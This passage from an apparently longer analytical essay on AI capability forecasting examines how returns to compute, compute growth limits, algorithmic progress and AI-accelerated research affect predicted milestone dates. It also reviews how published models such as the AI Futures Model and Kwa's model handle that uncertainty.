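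Existing commitments delay the response. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported from the company's IPO filing that it had committed to at least $475 billion in future cloud computing, and to as much as $750 billion including leased chips. Anthropic owes much of the cloud money no matter how little its customers use its models, and many of them can cut their usage with little or no notice. Its revenue could therefore fall well before its compute does.

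Increasing compute also takes time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the lead time at about half a year for buying chips, 1 to 2 years for building a data centre, and 2 to 3 years for a very large one with its own power plant. A new cutting-edge chip factory takes 4 to 5 years.

Because of these delays, the correlation should matter more for distant milestones. Suppose the return turns out 20% lower than expected, and compute growth falls by 20% two years later. A milestone expected in 5 years would then take 7.3 years, about one year longer than with the lower return alone. For a milestone expected in 2 years, the slowdown in compute would add only about six weeks.

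A single correlation coefficient may also understate the risk of very late dates. Investors might tolerate moderately disappointing returns but withdraw funding if returns collapsed. Compute growth would then depend strongly on returns in the worst cases and hardly at all otherwise. A forecaster can model this by making a funding cut more likely when returns fall below some threshold.

### Inferring algorithmic progress from the return

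The fixed-algorithm return is also linked to algorithmic progress. The capability growth equation introduced at the start can be rearranged as

algorithmic progress = capability growth / fixed-algorithm return − compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to the non-Chinese models in METR's data that have compute estimates. They estimated that efficiency grows by 1.265 natural-log units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.667 to 3.614. This is the 3.5-fold yearly gain given earlier, with an interval of about 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

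On the logarithmic scale, the interval extends 2.35 above the central estimate but only 0.60 below it. This asymmetry again comes from dividing by the return. With the rounded values from before, lowering the return of 0.454 by 0.2 raises algorithmic progress by 3.0 doublings a year, while raising the return by 0.2 reduces progress by only 1.2 doublings a year.

Subtracting compute growth makes the proportional error larger. A 10% error in the earlier figure of 3.78 doublings of effective compute a year is 0.38 doublings. Compute growth accounts for 2 of those 3.78 doublings. If the forecaster knows that part exactly, the whole error falls on the remaining 1.78, and 0.38 is 21% of 1.78.

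To calculate the interval, Whitfill and colleagues resampled METR's data 10,000 times. The resampling was paired, so capability growth and compute growth in each round came from the same set of models. If a round includes models that make capability growth look fast, they may well make compute growth look fast too. The equation subtracts one from the other, so part of the error cancels.

Correlation between errors in capability growth and compute growth can noticeably change the uncertainty in algorithmic progress. If the return is fixed at 0.454 and the errors are 9% in capability growth and 12% in compute growth, the standard deviation of algorithmic progress is 0.42 doublings a year when the errors are independent and 0.30 when their correlation is 0.5.

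In each round, Whitfill and colleagues also drew a return from a normal distribution around their estimate. They could draw it separately because they estimated the return from different data, on the Llama and Qwen model families. The normal distribution would make an average of the draws unreliable, but their interval uses percentiles.

A forecaster can also use the equation to check whether estimates from different papers are consistent with the observed trend when combined. Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, or 3.3 doublings. Together with 2 compute doublings a year and a return of 0.454, this implies that the time horizon has been doubling every 5 months, instead of the observed 7. A forecaster who believes the tenfold figure has to lower the return to about 0.32 or argue that the capability trend is faster. A faster trend is plausible for models from 2024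 onwards, whose horizon has doubled every 4.7 months.

### When a higher return means a later date

In the basic formula for the wait, a higher return always brings the milestone closer. But it can delay the milestone when compute growth slows and the forecaster keeps the return consistent with past progress.

Suppose algorithmic progress continues at its past rate. Substituting the expression for algorithmic progress into the capability growth equation gives

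future capability growth = past capability growth − r × (past compute growth − future compute growth)

where r is the fixed-algorithm return. The past trend is a fact that every value of r has to explain. If r is high, compute must have produced more of the past progress and algorithms less, so a slowdown in compute does more damage.

The next table shows the horizon doubling time if compute growth halves, from 2 doublings a year to 1. The horizon was doubling every 7 months before the slowdown. In the last column, the forecaster mistakenly holds algorithmic progress at 1.8 doublings a year regardless of the return.

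| Fixed-algorithm return | Algorithmic progress that fits the past (doublings a year) | Algorithmic progress continues | Algorithmic progress halves too | Algorithmic progress held at 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.9 | 8.2 months | 14 months | 17.3 months |
| 0.454 | 1.8 | 9.5 months | 14 months | 9.5 months |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 10.8 months | 14 months | 7.2 months |

If algorithmic progress continues, the wait from a 16-hour to a one-month horizon grows from 24 months to 28, 32 or 36 months, depending on the return to compute, and the highest return gives the latest date. In the mistaken column, the lowest return gives the latest date, and the range is much wider. That column's low-return row combines poor returns to compute with only moderate algorithmic progress, which together could not have produced the 7-month trend.

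If compute doubles 3 times a year instead of 2, the same formula gives a horizon doubling time of 6.1 months at a return of 0.25 and 5.2 months at 0.60, so a higher return again means an earlier date. The return has no effect if the pace of compute growth doesn't change. Forecasters therefore need to know more about the return the further they expect compute to depart from its trend.

The source of the heavy tail can also reverse. If compute stopped growing altogether, the very late dates would come from high returns, not from returns near zero. Algorithmic progress alone would double the horizon every 9.9 months at a return of 0.25 and every 23 months at 0.60. As the return approaches the trend return of 0.86, the doubling time approaches infinity, because compute would then have produced all the past progress.

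If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, both parts of effective compute growth halve. Capability growth halves too, and the doubling time becomes 14 months whatever the return. Whitfill and colleagues derive the proportional slowdown from a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute available for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can only stay constant if the top and bottom grow equally fast, which gives

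algorithmic progress = (λ / β) × growth of experimental compute

When compute growth changes, algorithmic progress approaches its new rate gradually. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half the adjustment takes a matter of months, or slightly longer during a slowdown. In their model, the column where algorithmic progress continues would apply only for a short period after compute growth slowed.

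The result is less exact if researchers' labour also matters. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add staff numbers to the research equation and assume they keep growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, which would make the doubling time 12.7 months. They conclude that adding labour changes their predictions little. The size of the effect depends on how well researchers can make up for scarce compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate this from companies' data was inconclusive.

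The same issue affects forecasts that use the trend return. With a fixed-algorithm return of 0.454, halving compute growth while algorithmic progress continues raises capability growth per compute doubling from 0.86 to 1.26. The trend return and compute growth then move in opposite directions, even though neither the models nor the measurements have changed. Drawing them independently would therefore underestimate capability growth in slow-compute scenarios.

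### Simulating the quantities jointly

Instead of guessing one overall correlation, a forecaster can build these links into a simulation. Each simulated timeline goes through the following steps:

1. Resample the AI models in the dataset. From the same resample, calculate past capability growth, past compute growth and the level of the best current model, which sets the gap.
2. Draw a fixed-algorithm return from a distribution that reflects the differences between model families and allows only positive values.
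3. Calculate past algorithmic progress from these three rates instead of drawing it separately.
4. Check that the result is plausible. With a median return of 0.60 and a log standard deviation of 0.31, as in the earlier prediction for a new model family, about one draw in eight exceeds the trend return of 0.86 and implies that algorithms got worse. Drop such draws or give them less weight, and do the same for draws that conflict with independent evidence on algorithmic progress.
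5. Draw future compute growth as a multiple of the past rate from step 1. Make it depend on the return, with a delay of a year or more, and add separate variation for politics, electricity supply and other causes that have little to do with returns.
6. Draw how strongly algorithmic progress responds to compute, from no response to a fully proportional one.
7. Add future compute growth to future algorithmic progress, multiply by the return, and divide the gap by the result. If the rates change along the way, add up progress year by year until it closes the gap.

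For step 5, suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The forecaster can set

ln r = ln(median r) + s_r × z₁

ln m = ln(median m) + s_m × (ρ × z₁ + √(1 − ρ²) × z₂)

where m is the multiple of past compute growth and s_m is its log standard deviation. This gives a correlation of ρ between the two logarithms. Evidence for ρ is weak, so the forecaster should run the simulation with several values, including zero, and report how much the late percentiles move. Dropping draws in step 4 will change the correlation slightly.

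A simple test for errors in the code is to set future compute growth equal to past compute growth and leave algorithmic progress on trend. Every simulated wait should then equal the gap divided by past capability growth in that resample, whatever return the simulation drew. If the return still affects the dates, the simulation has broken the link between the return and past algorithmic progress.

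## What if compute growth or returns change before the milestone?

The formula W = G × D / r assumes that compute growth and the return both stay constant until the milestone arrives. If either changes on the way, a forecaster can split the calculation into two steps. The gap and the return determine how many compute doublings the milestone requires, which is G / r. The compute path then determines when those doublings arrive. If N(t) is the number of compute doublings completed t years from now, the wait is the value of t at which

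N(t) = G / r

With steady growth, N(t) is g × t, which gives the original formula.

Suppose compute grows 2.6-fold a year, or 1.38 doublings, for three years and then slows to half a doubling a year. At the central return, reaching the milestone takes 4 doublings of compute, which is about the number needed to go from a 16-hour to a one-month time horizon at the trend return of 0.86.

| Return | Doublings required | Wait without a slowdown (years) | Wait with the slowdown (years) |
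|---|---|---|---|
| A third higher | 3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Central | 4 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| A third lower | 6 | 4.4 | 6.7 |

Compute doubles 4.1 times in the three years before growth slows, and the central forecast reaches the milestone just before then. With the low return, reaching the milestone takes another 1.9 doublings, which come at a rate of one every two years instead of one every nine months.

Lower returns still always mean later dates, so the 10th percentile of the return still gives the 90th percentile of the wait. If the log standard deviation of the return is 0.27, the 80% range is 2.1 to 6.0 years with the slowdown and 2.1 to 4.1 years without it. The median is 2.9 years in both cases, so readers couldn't see the slowdown's effect from the median alone.

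Errors in estimating the gap also matter more. With the slowdown, a 10% larger gap makes the wait 22% longer, instead of 10%. The timing of the slowdown matters even more. If fast growth lasts two years instead of three, the central estimate of the wait rises from 2.9 to 4.5 years.

### Limits on compute growth

There are good reasons to expect compute growth to slow somewhat. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a model and deploying it. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. That trend would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes about six doublings, so the delay would roughly halve average growth, from 1.2 doublings a year to 0.6.

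Training compute can grow faster than total compute for a while. Epoch AI thought that developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their chips. But final training runs made up about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so that share can rise at most tenfold, or 3.3 doublings. Moving chips to training also leaves fewer for experiments, which slows the search for better algorithms.

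The same limit applies worldwide. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that global AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the training compute of leading language models. If both rates continued, the share of the world's chips needed for the largest training runs would grow by about half every year. Once that share stops growing, training compute can grow only as fast as the chip supply, unless runs get longer. Growth would then fall from 2.3 doublings a year to 1.7, so a given number of doublings would take about a third longer.

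Local opposition adds to these constraints. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and cancellations over three years totalled $85 billion. That is still small compared with what five technology companies planned to invest in 2026 alone, which was up to $828 billion.

Lead times could also be shorter than expected. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years. Epoch AI considers it plausible that lead times grow by only four months for each tenfold increase, though it still expects a slowdown.

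### Projections with slower compute

Whitfill and colleagues calculated how slower compute growth would affect time horizons. They used OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030 and then held growth at the 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028, after which its growth slows. In their model, horizon growth slows in the same proportion.

A one-month horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it arrives 7 years later than the trend implies, because the 80% horizon lags behind the 50% one and more of its growth has to happen after compute slows. A one-week horizon at 50% success is closer, so it is delayed by only 2 years.

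The two one-month delays give a rough idea of how slow progress becomes. Reaching 80% success requires another 2 to 2.6 doublings, which would take 14 to 18 months on trend. The slowdown adds about three years to that, so each horizon doubling takes around two years instead of 7 months.

These projections date from November 2025, and models have since improved faster than the long-run trend they were based on. At 7 months per doubling, o3's horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025 would have reached 12 hours in November 2026, but METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in spring 2026. If the best model had a 16-hour horizon in May 2026, the horizon would reach one month by about mid-2028 even at the 7-month pace, roughly when the projected slowdown begins. The 2033 date therefore looks too late on OpenAI's compute path, but the reasoning still applies to more distant milestones.

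### Falling returns and capability ceilings

The projections above hold the return constant. Because the Llama and Qwen data hint that it declines as compute grows, Whitfill and colleagues also fitted a more flexible curve:

log(time horizon) = constant + β × (X^ρ − 1) / ρ

The return at training compute X is β × X^ρ, which is constant when ρ is zero. The best fit has a negative ρ, so each doubling of compute adds less than the one before. With this curve, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grows from 2 to 7 years.

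A negative ρ also implies a ceiling. As compute grows, X^ρ shrinks towards zero, so the logarithm of the horizon can never exceed the constant plus β / |ρ|. To see how far away the ceiling is, let r be the current return and h the number of compute doublings it takes for the return to halve, which equals 1 / |ρ|. Adding up all future gains gives

remaining horizon doublings = r × h / ln 2

If the return starts at 0.454 and halves every 10 compute doublings, the horizon can double only 6.6 more times. Starting from 16 hours, it would never exceed about 1,500 hours, or nine months of work. The next table assumes that effective compute grows by 3.78 doublings a year, as in the earlier example.

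| Horizon to reach | Compute doublings, constant return | Compute doublings, falling return | Wait, constant return (years) | Wait, falling return (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 7.5 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Six months | 13.1 | 35 | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| One year | 15.3 | Never enough | 4.1 | Never |

When a milestone is near the ceiling, a small error in the return can change the forecast from reaching it late to never reaching it. If the starting return were 10% lower, the six-month horizon would also be out of reach.

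The evidence for a ceiling is weak, however. The flexible curve raises the R² only from 0.949 to 0.972, and it is based on the same two model families. The ceiling also depends on the formula. If the return instead falls in proportion to 1 / (1 + n / 10), where n is the number of compute doublings from now, there is no ceiling, and the horizon reaches one year after 36 compute doublings, or 9.6 years. The two curves would be hard to distinguish in most datasets. After five doublings, the return is 67% of its starting value on this curve and 71% on the fitted type of curve, and after ten it is 50% on both.

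Better algorithms may also raise the limit. A method that lengthens the horizon at every level of compute would do this by raising the constant in the equation. If a method only multiplies effective compute, developers move along the same curve and still can't pass the limit. The separate constants in Whitfill and colleagues' fit are compatible with either possibility.

### AI that speeds up AI research

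Faster algorithmic progress could offset slower compute growth. In the opening example, suppose the doublings refer to effective compute and, after the third year, AI systems that help with research add one doubling a year. Effective compute then grows by 1.5 doublings a year instead of 0.5, and with the low return, the milestone arrives after 4.2 years instead of 6.7.

The best evidence that AI is already having such an effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

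Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

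This speed-up doesn't directly measure the return r, because faster compute growth or faster algorithmic progress would also make the index grow faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. This evidence points to faster algorithmic progress.

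Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for capability growth to double. The rounded figures from earlier give a similar multiple of 3.1, because doubling the growth rate of effective compute with compute growth unchanged requires 5.56 doublings a year from algorithms instead of 1.78.

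Doubling the fixed-algorithm return, from 0.454 to 0.91, would produce the same rise in the index. The cause of the speed-up matters if compute stops growing while algorithmic progress continues. The horizon would then double every 4.8 months if the cause was better algorithms, but only every 7.4 months if it was a higher return.

Even if the cause is algorithmic progress, it may still depend on compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%. Tadepalli uses a model in which

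software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, tripling the rate of software progress takes 7.4 times as much research labour if research compute stays fixed, but only 4.2 times as much if research compute doubles. A later shortage of compute could therefore reverse part of the speed-up.

To turn METR's estimate into dates, a forecaster has to apply it to the right baseline. Tadepalli cites METR's updated figures, in which the time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019 to 2025 but every 131 days since 2023. The 131-day figure is the better match because METR's comparison period began in March 2024. At that pace, going from 16 to 167 hours takes 14.6 months. A speed-up of 1.3 times would cut this to 11.2 months, 2 times to 7.3 months, and 3 times to 4.9 months. These figures hold only if Anthropic's index gains carry over to the time horizon and the pace stays constant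 from now on.

The pace of progress may change. Cotra points out that each improvement takes more work to find than the last, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the faster rate. If AI's contribution grows faster than that, progress accelerates further. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Much more is needed for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in compute or staff. Research productivity would have to rise by 15% to 25% per index point, the threshold given earlier, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which is 9% a point if the gain is spread evenly. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but also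 that the gain per point has been increasing. Their paper came out in September, before METR's assessment, and Cotra reports that Anthropic staff now informally put the gain at about twelvefold.

AI might also produce only a temporary burst of progress. Suppose training involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated that process's compute use, training would still need half as much compute as before, so the gain would equal one doubling of compute. Further progress would then depend on the process that AI can't improve.

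Feedback from AI research also brings forward the central dates more than the late tail. AI systems have to become capable before they can speed up research much, and they reach that point later in simulations where returns are low. The speedup therefore starts late in the simulations with the longest timelines.

### Which growth curve?

Feedback is one reason time horizons might grow faster than exponentially. Another, from METR, is that an AI able to do everything people can do would arguably have an infinite time horizon. If so, growth must eventually outpace any exponential trend.

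A simple way to represent this is to make each horizon doubling take a fixed fraction less time than the one before. If the first takes T months and each later one takes a fraction d less, then G doublings take

T × (1 − (1 − d)^G) / d

If T is 7 months and d is 0.1, even infinitely many doublings take 70 months in total. A negative d makes each doubling take longer than the last. The next table starts from a 16-hour horizon.

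| Horizon to reach | Each doubling 10% faster (months) | Constant pace (months) | Each doubling 10% slower (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 21 | 24 | 27 |
| One working year | 36 | 49 | 66 |
| 125 working years | 54 | 98 | 194 |

The choice of curve hardly affects the wait for a one-month horizon, but it changes the wait for a 125-year horizon by a factor of more than three. METR notes that a similar parameter can move the AI Futures Model's date for automated coding between 2028 and 2050. The return still matters under faster-than-exponential growth. If compute grows steadily, T is still D / r, so halving the starting return doubles every wait in the table.

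Past data can't settle which curve is right. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, the reanalysis that fitted four growth curves equally well to METR's results, gives these dates for 50% success:

| Curve for the logarithm of the horizon | One-month horizon, average date | 95% interval | 125-year horizon, average date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 |
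| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 |
| S-curve with a ceiling | Almost never | None | Almost never |

The dates predicted by the three rising curves differ by 10 months for a one-month horizon and by more than two and a half years for a 125-year horizon. The S-curve levels off before reaching either. A forecaster who gave all four curves equal weight would have a median date of about mid-2028 for the one-month horizon, but no 80th-percentile date, because they would assign nearly a quarter of the probability to never reaching it. The analysis treats the human completion times as exact, so all its intervals are too narrow.

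The paper also fits a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. A forecast of such a date from this trend would mostly reflect the forecaster's prior belief.

Other capability measures show that progress has sped up, but not which curve it will follow. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to each of four measures and tested how well they predicted later models. Three measures showed acceleration. A pair of straight lines described them best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier models, but several accelerating curves did nearly as well. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems where models get only five attempts, showed no acceleration.

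If the trend is a pair of straight lines, the pace increased once, and a forecaster can keep the constant-rate formula and use the newer, faster slope. But if the trend is an accelerating curve, even the newer slope will soon be too slow.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) proposes instead that growth is heading for a plateau. On this view, gains from larger models and more data had already levelled off, and reasoning abilities kept overall capability rising for a time. The faster pace that METR found at Anthropic by October counts against a plateau that had already begun, but it doesn't rule out a later one.

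Progress could also accelerate and then plateau. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes human researchers first producing steady exponential growth in capability. Growth then accelerates as AI shortens each research cycle, and becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, once the cycles can't get any shorter. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches an absolute limit. A one-month horizon could arrive during the acceleration and a 125-year horizon long after it, so a curve that predicts the nearer date well may be badly wrong about the later one.

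## How have published forecasts handled this uncertainty?

Few published forecasts sample a value for the capability gained per compute doubling and then divide by it. Forecasters usually put the uncertainty in the effective compute that a milestone requires, in a doubling time, or in the reciprocal of the capability gain, which they choose directly. None of these approaches can produce the heavy tail that comes from dividing by gains near zero. Some of the forecasts still have 90th percentiles decades away, mostly because they assume input growth will slow and allow for errors in their own models.

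### Starting from a compute requirement

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" is the best-known early example. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something comparable to the human brain, projected the growth of effective compute, and got a median arrival date of 2050 for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution.

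In this approach, the compute requirement replaces G / r, the number of compute doublings still needed. A forecaster who doesn't know the requirement to within a factor of a million is uncertain by about 20 doublings. That is a wide range, but converting it to dates only requires dividing by the growth rate of effective compute. If the logarithm of the requirement follows a bell curve and growth is steady, the forecast dates are spread symmetrically around the median.

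Epoch AI's Direct Approach instead estimates the requirement as the compute a model would need before people could no longer tell its writing from a human's over the length of a scientific paper. Human judges need more text to spot the difference than an ideal statistical judge would, and the ratio between the two amounts is called the "slowdown factor". Based on an internal poll, Epoch AI gave this factor a lognormal distribution with a median of 53.1, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290, and called it perhaps the most subjective input.

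A return is still hidden in this method. Suppose a model's excess loss (how far its text predictions fall short of the best possible) shrinks with compute as C^(−a). Then

ln(required compute) = (ln(length of text) − ln(slowdown factor)) / a + constant

The exponent a plays the same role as r. Moving from the median slowdown factor to the 15th percentile, a factor of 5.4, multiplies the compute requirement by about 76,000 if a is 0.15 and by about 21 million if a is 0.10. These exponents are only illustrative, but they show that a modest error in the denominator can affect the result as much as a wide distribution in the numerator.

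The Direct Approach also needs a projection of how compute will grow. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compared Epoch AI's inputs with those of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest that closed in October 2022. Among the inputs both groups estimated, yearly growth in spending caused the largest differences in results, closely followed by algorithmic progress. Some of the disagreement may only reflect newer research that the contestants didn't have.

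Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE kept the brain-based requirement but added a second quantity, the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of AI research tasks and AI that can do all of them. With Davidson's settings, the Full Takeoff Model gave 2040 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can. Correcting only the growth rates, using newer data on compute and algorithms, moved that date about a decade earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

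### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replaced the comparison with the brain by a measured trend. Its AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, an AI that can take over all the coding at a leading AI company. The time horizon has one purpose in the model, which is to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires:

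1. The modellers simulate past progress with human researchers only, to estimate effective compute at each date.
2. They plot the time horizon against effective compute instead of against time.
3. They extend the curve until the horizon reaches the length they think an Automated Coder needs, and read off the effective compute at that point.
4. They simulate future compute, staff and AI assistance to find out when effective compute gets there.

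The return is the slope of the curve in step 2, but the forecasters choose the horizon's present doubling time, T, instead of guessing the slope directly. Eli Lifland used a median of 5.5 months for T. If effective compute keeps growing at its past rate, that rate cancels out, as it does with the trend return, leaving W = G × T. The wait is then proportional to T, the quantity the forecaster is uncertain about, so a forecast includes very long waits only if the forecaster deliberately includes very long doubling times.

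Lifland's overall December 2025 forecast for the Automated Coder had a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. Those dates are 1.5, 6.5 and 59 years from the end of 2025. The 90th percentile wait is nine times the median, while the median is only about four times the 10th percentile. The forecast therefore has a longer late tail than a lognormal with the same median and 10th percentile, which would put the 90th percentile around 2054. A 27% error in the return, the spread between the LLaMA families, would on its own make the 90th percentile wait only 1.4 times the median.

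Much of the tail was already in the model's output. With Lifland's parameters, the median was late 2030 and the 90th percentile was 2062. Lifland moved the median later mainly to account for unknown errors in the model and possible shortages of training data. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that uncertainty spreads over more years when timelines look longer, partly because compute and human labour grow more slowly further into the future.

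*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Thomas Kwa published with METR in February 2026, shows the size of that effect. Its compute path after 2030 imitates the AI Futures Model's. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, doubling every 9 months, but only 1.25-fold a year by 2058, doubling every 37 months. If a forecast underestimates the compute required by one doubling, the resulting delay is therefore about four times as long at the end of the path as at the start.

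In the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, one of the modellers raised the present doubling time to 9.5 months and left everything else at its starting value. The model then predicted that the Automated Coder would arrive in December 2039. The new doubling time was 1.7 times Lifland's median, but the wait was nearly three times as long, assuming the predicted date before the change was early 2031.

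In the same test, a much smaller change to another parameter could shift the forecast as much. This parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. At 1, every doubling takes the same amount of effective compute. Below 1, doublings get easier, as in the accelerating curves discussed earlier. Setting it to 0.99, so that doublings barely got easier, gave a forecast of January 2040. Kwa found that this parameter could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and cited this as a reason for building a model without time horizons.

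That range probably overstates the uncertainty somewhat, because it comes from changing one input and holding the rest fixed. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, got a five-year delay, to 2034, when he switched to a plain exponential, but he doubted that the other parameters should stay the same. If the trend has to reach infinity eventually, it may be sensible to require a horizon of many years for an Automated Coder. Someone who prefers an exponential interprets horizons differently and might require only a month or a year. The curve and the gap are therefore correlated, and a forecaster who samples them independently will generate some combinations that nobody believes.

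Lifland's median requirement was 125 years of work, and until the spring of 2026 Kokotajlo's was 3 years. That gap alone is 5.4 doublings, or about two and a half years at 5.5 months per doubling.

The model includes one correlation, between how quickly coding ability improves and how quickly AI gets better at "research taste", which means choosing and interpreting experiments. This links early dates for the Automated Coder with fast progress afterwards, so it mostly affects what happens after that milestone. Compute follows a projected path, and the model, unlike GATE, has no feedback from the wider economy, so disappointing returns can't lead investors to cut spending.

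### Kwa's model: choosing the reciprocal directly

Kwa cut the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to 8. The milestone is also different. It is the date when AI can do 99% of the work of AI research and development, and the share f that it can do follows an S-curve in effective compute:

f = σ(v × (ln(effective compute) − ln E))

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the work. The parameter v is the return to effective compute, meaning how much automation a given proportional increase brings. The share of work AI can do rises from 50% to 73% when the logarithm of effective compute rises by 1/v from its value at E.

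Algorithmic efficiency S grows according to

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

where L is human labour, C is compute and β has the same role as in the research equation given earlier. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so they concentrate on fewer tasks as f rises.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Share of work automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
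| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Efficiency growth in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Human labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |

Kwa described these values as educated guesses, taken from other models and from asking around. The simulation draws each quantity that has a range independently from a triangular distribution, in which the probability rises linearly to a peak and then falls linearly to zero. Compute follows the single path given above, so the return cannot be correlated with it.

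Putting the distribution on 1/v determines the shape of the forecast. A simplified calculation shows how. It starts with 37.5% of the work automated and assumes that effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year, which is 5 times 2.6. Going from a share f₀ to 99% takes a rise in the logarithm of effective compute of

(1/v) × (ln 99 − ln(f₀ / (1 − f₀)))

For an f₀ of 37.5%, the second bracket is 5.1.

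| 1/v | Growth in effective compute from 50% to 73% | Growth needed to reach 99% | Wait at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5-fold | 2,100-fold | 3.0 years |
| 2.85 | 17-fold | 2 million-fold | 5.7 years |
| 4.2 | 67-fold | 2 billion-fold | 8.4 years |

The wait is proportional to 1/v, so if the triangular distribution for 1/v is symmetric, equal errors in either direction shift the date by equal amounts, and this term adds no skew. It also can't produce a heavy tail, because 1/v never exceeds 4.2. This means v never falls below 0.24, so no simulation includes a return near zero. The results therefore exclude the possibility that AI stalls at, say, 80% of research tasks.

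Putting the distribution on 1/v instead of v also raises the median wait. A symmetric triangular distribution on v between the same two limits, 0.24 and 0.67, is centered at 0.45, which corresponds to a 1/v of 2.2. The median wait in the simplified calculation would then fall from 5.7 to 4.4 years. Kwa notes that David Rein, a METR colleague, would raise the lower limit of 1/v to 2.1, which would move the middle of the range to 3.15 and the median wait to 6.3 years.

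Kwa gives the full model's median as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another. Most of the 40 simulated paths on the graphs reach 99% by the early to mid-2030s. The sensitivity analysis fixes one parameter at a time and samples the others. Higher values of 1/v and β delay the date most, and the other parameters have little effect. The median passes 2036 only when 1/v is above 3.6, which has roughly a 10% chance under a symmetric triangular distribution. A β of 0.9 moves the median to 2034.

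The pace of algorithmic progress is not on that list because Kwa set its starting value to fivefold a year, although its measurement is one of the two key uncertainties named in the same note. In the simplified calculation, Epoch AI's range of twofold to fiftyfold would give waits from 8.8 down to 3.0 years, about as wide a spread as 1/v gives. But sampling the two independently would exaggerate the uncertainty, because if effective compute has grown more slowly than Kwa thinks, each unit of it must have automated more of AI research to reach today's level, so 1/v should be smaller too.

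Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. Those exceptions cover most of the ways they could arrive much later. The model's narrow range of dates assumes that the trends continue and doesn't measure how likely that is.

### The 2026 revisions

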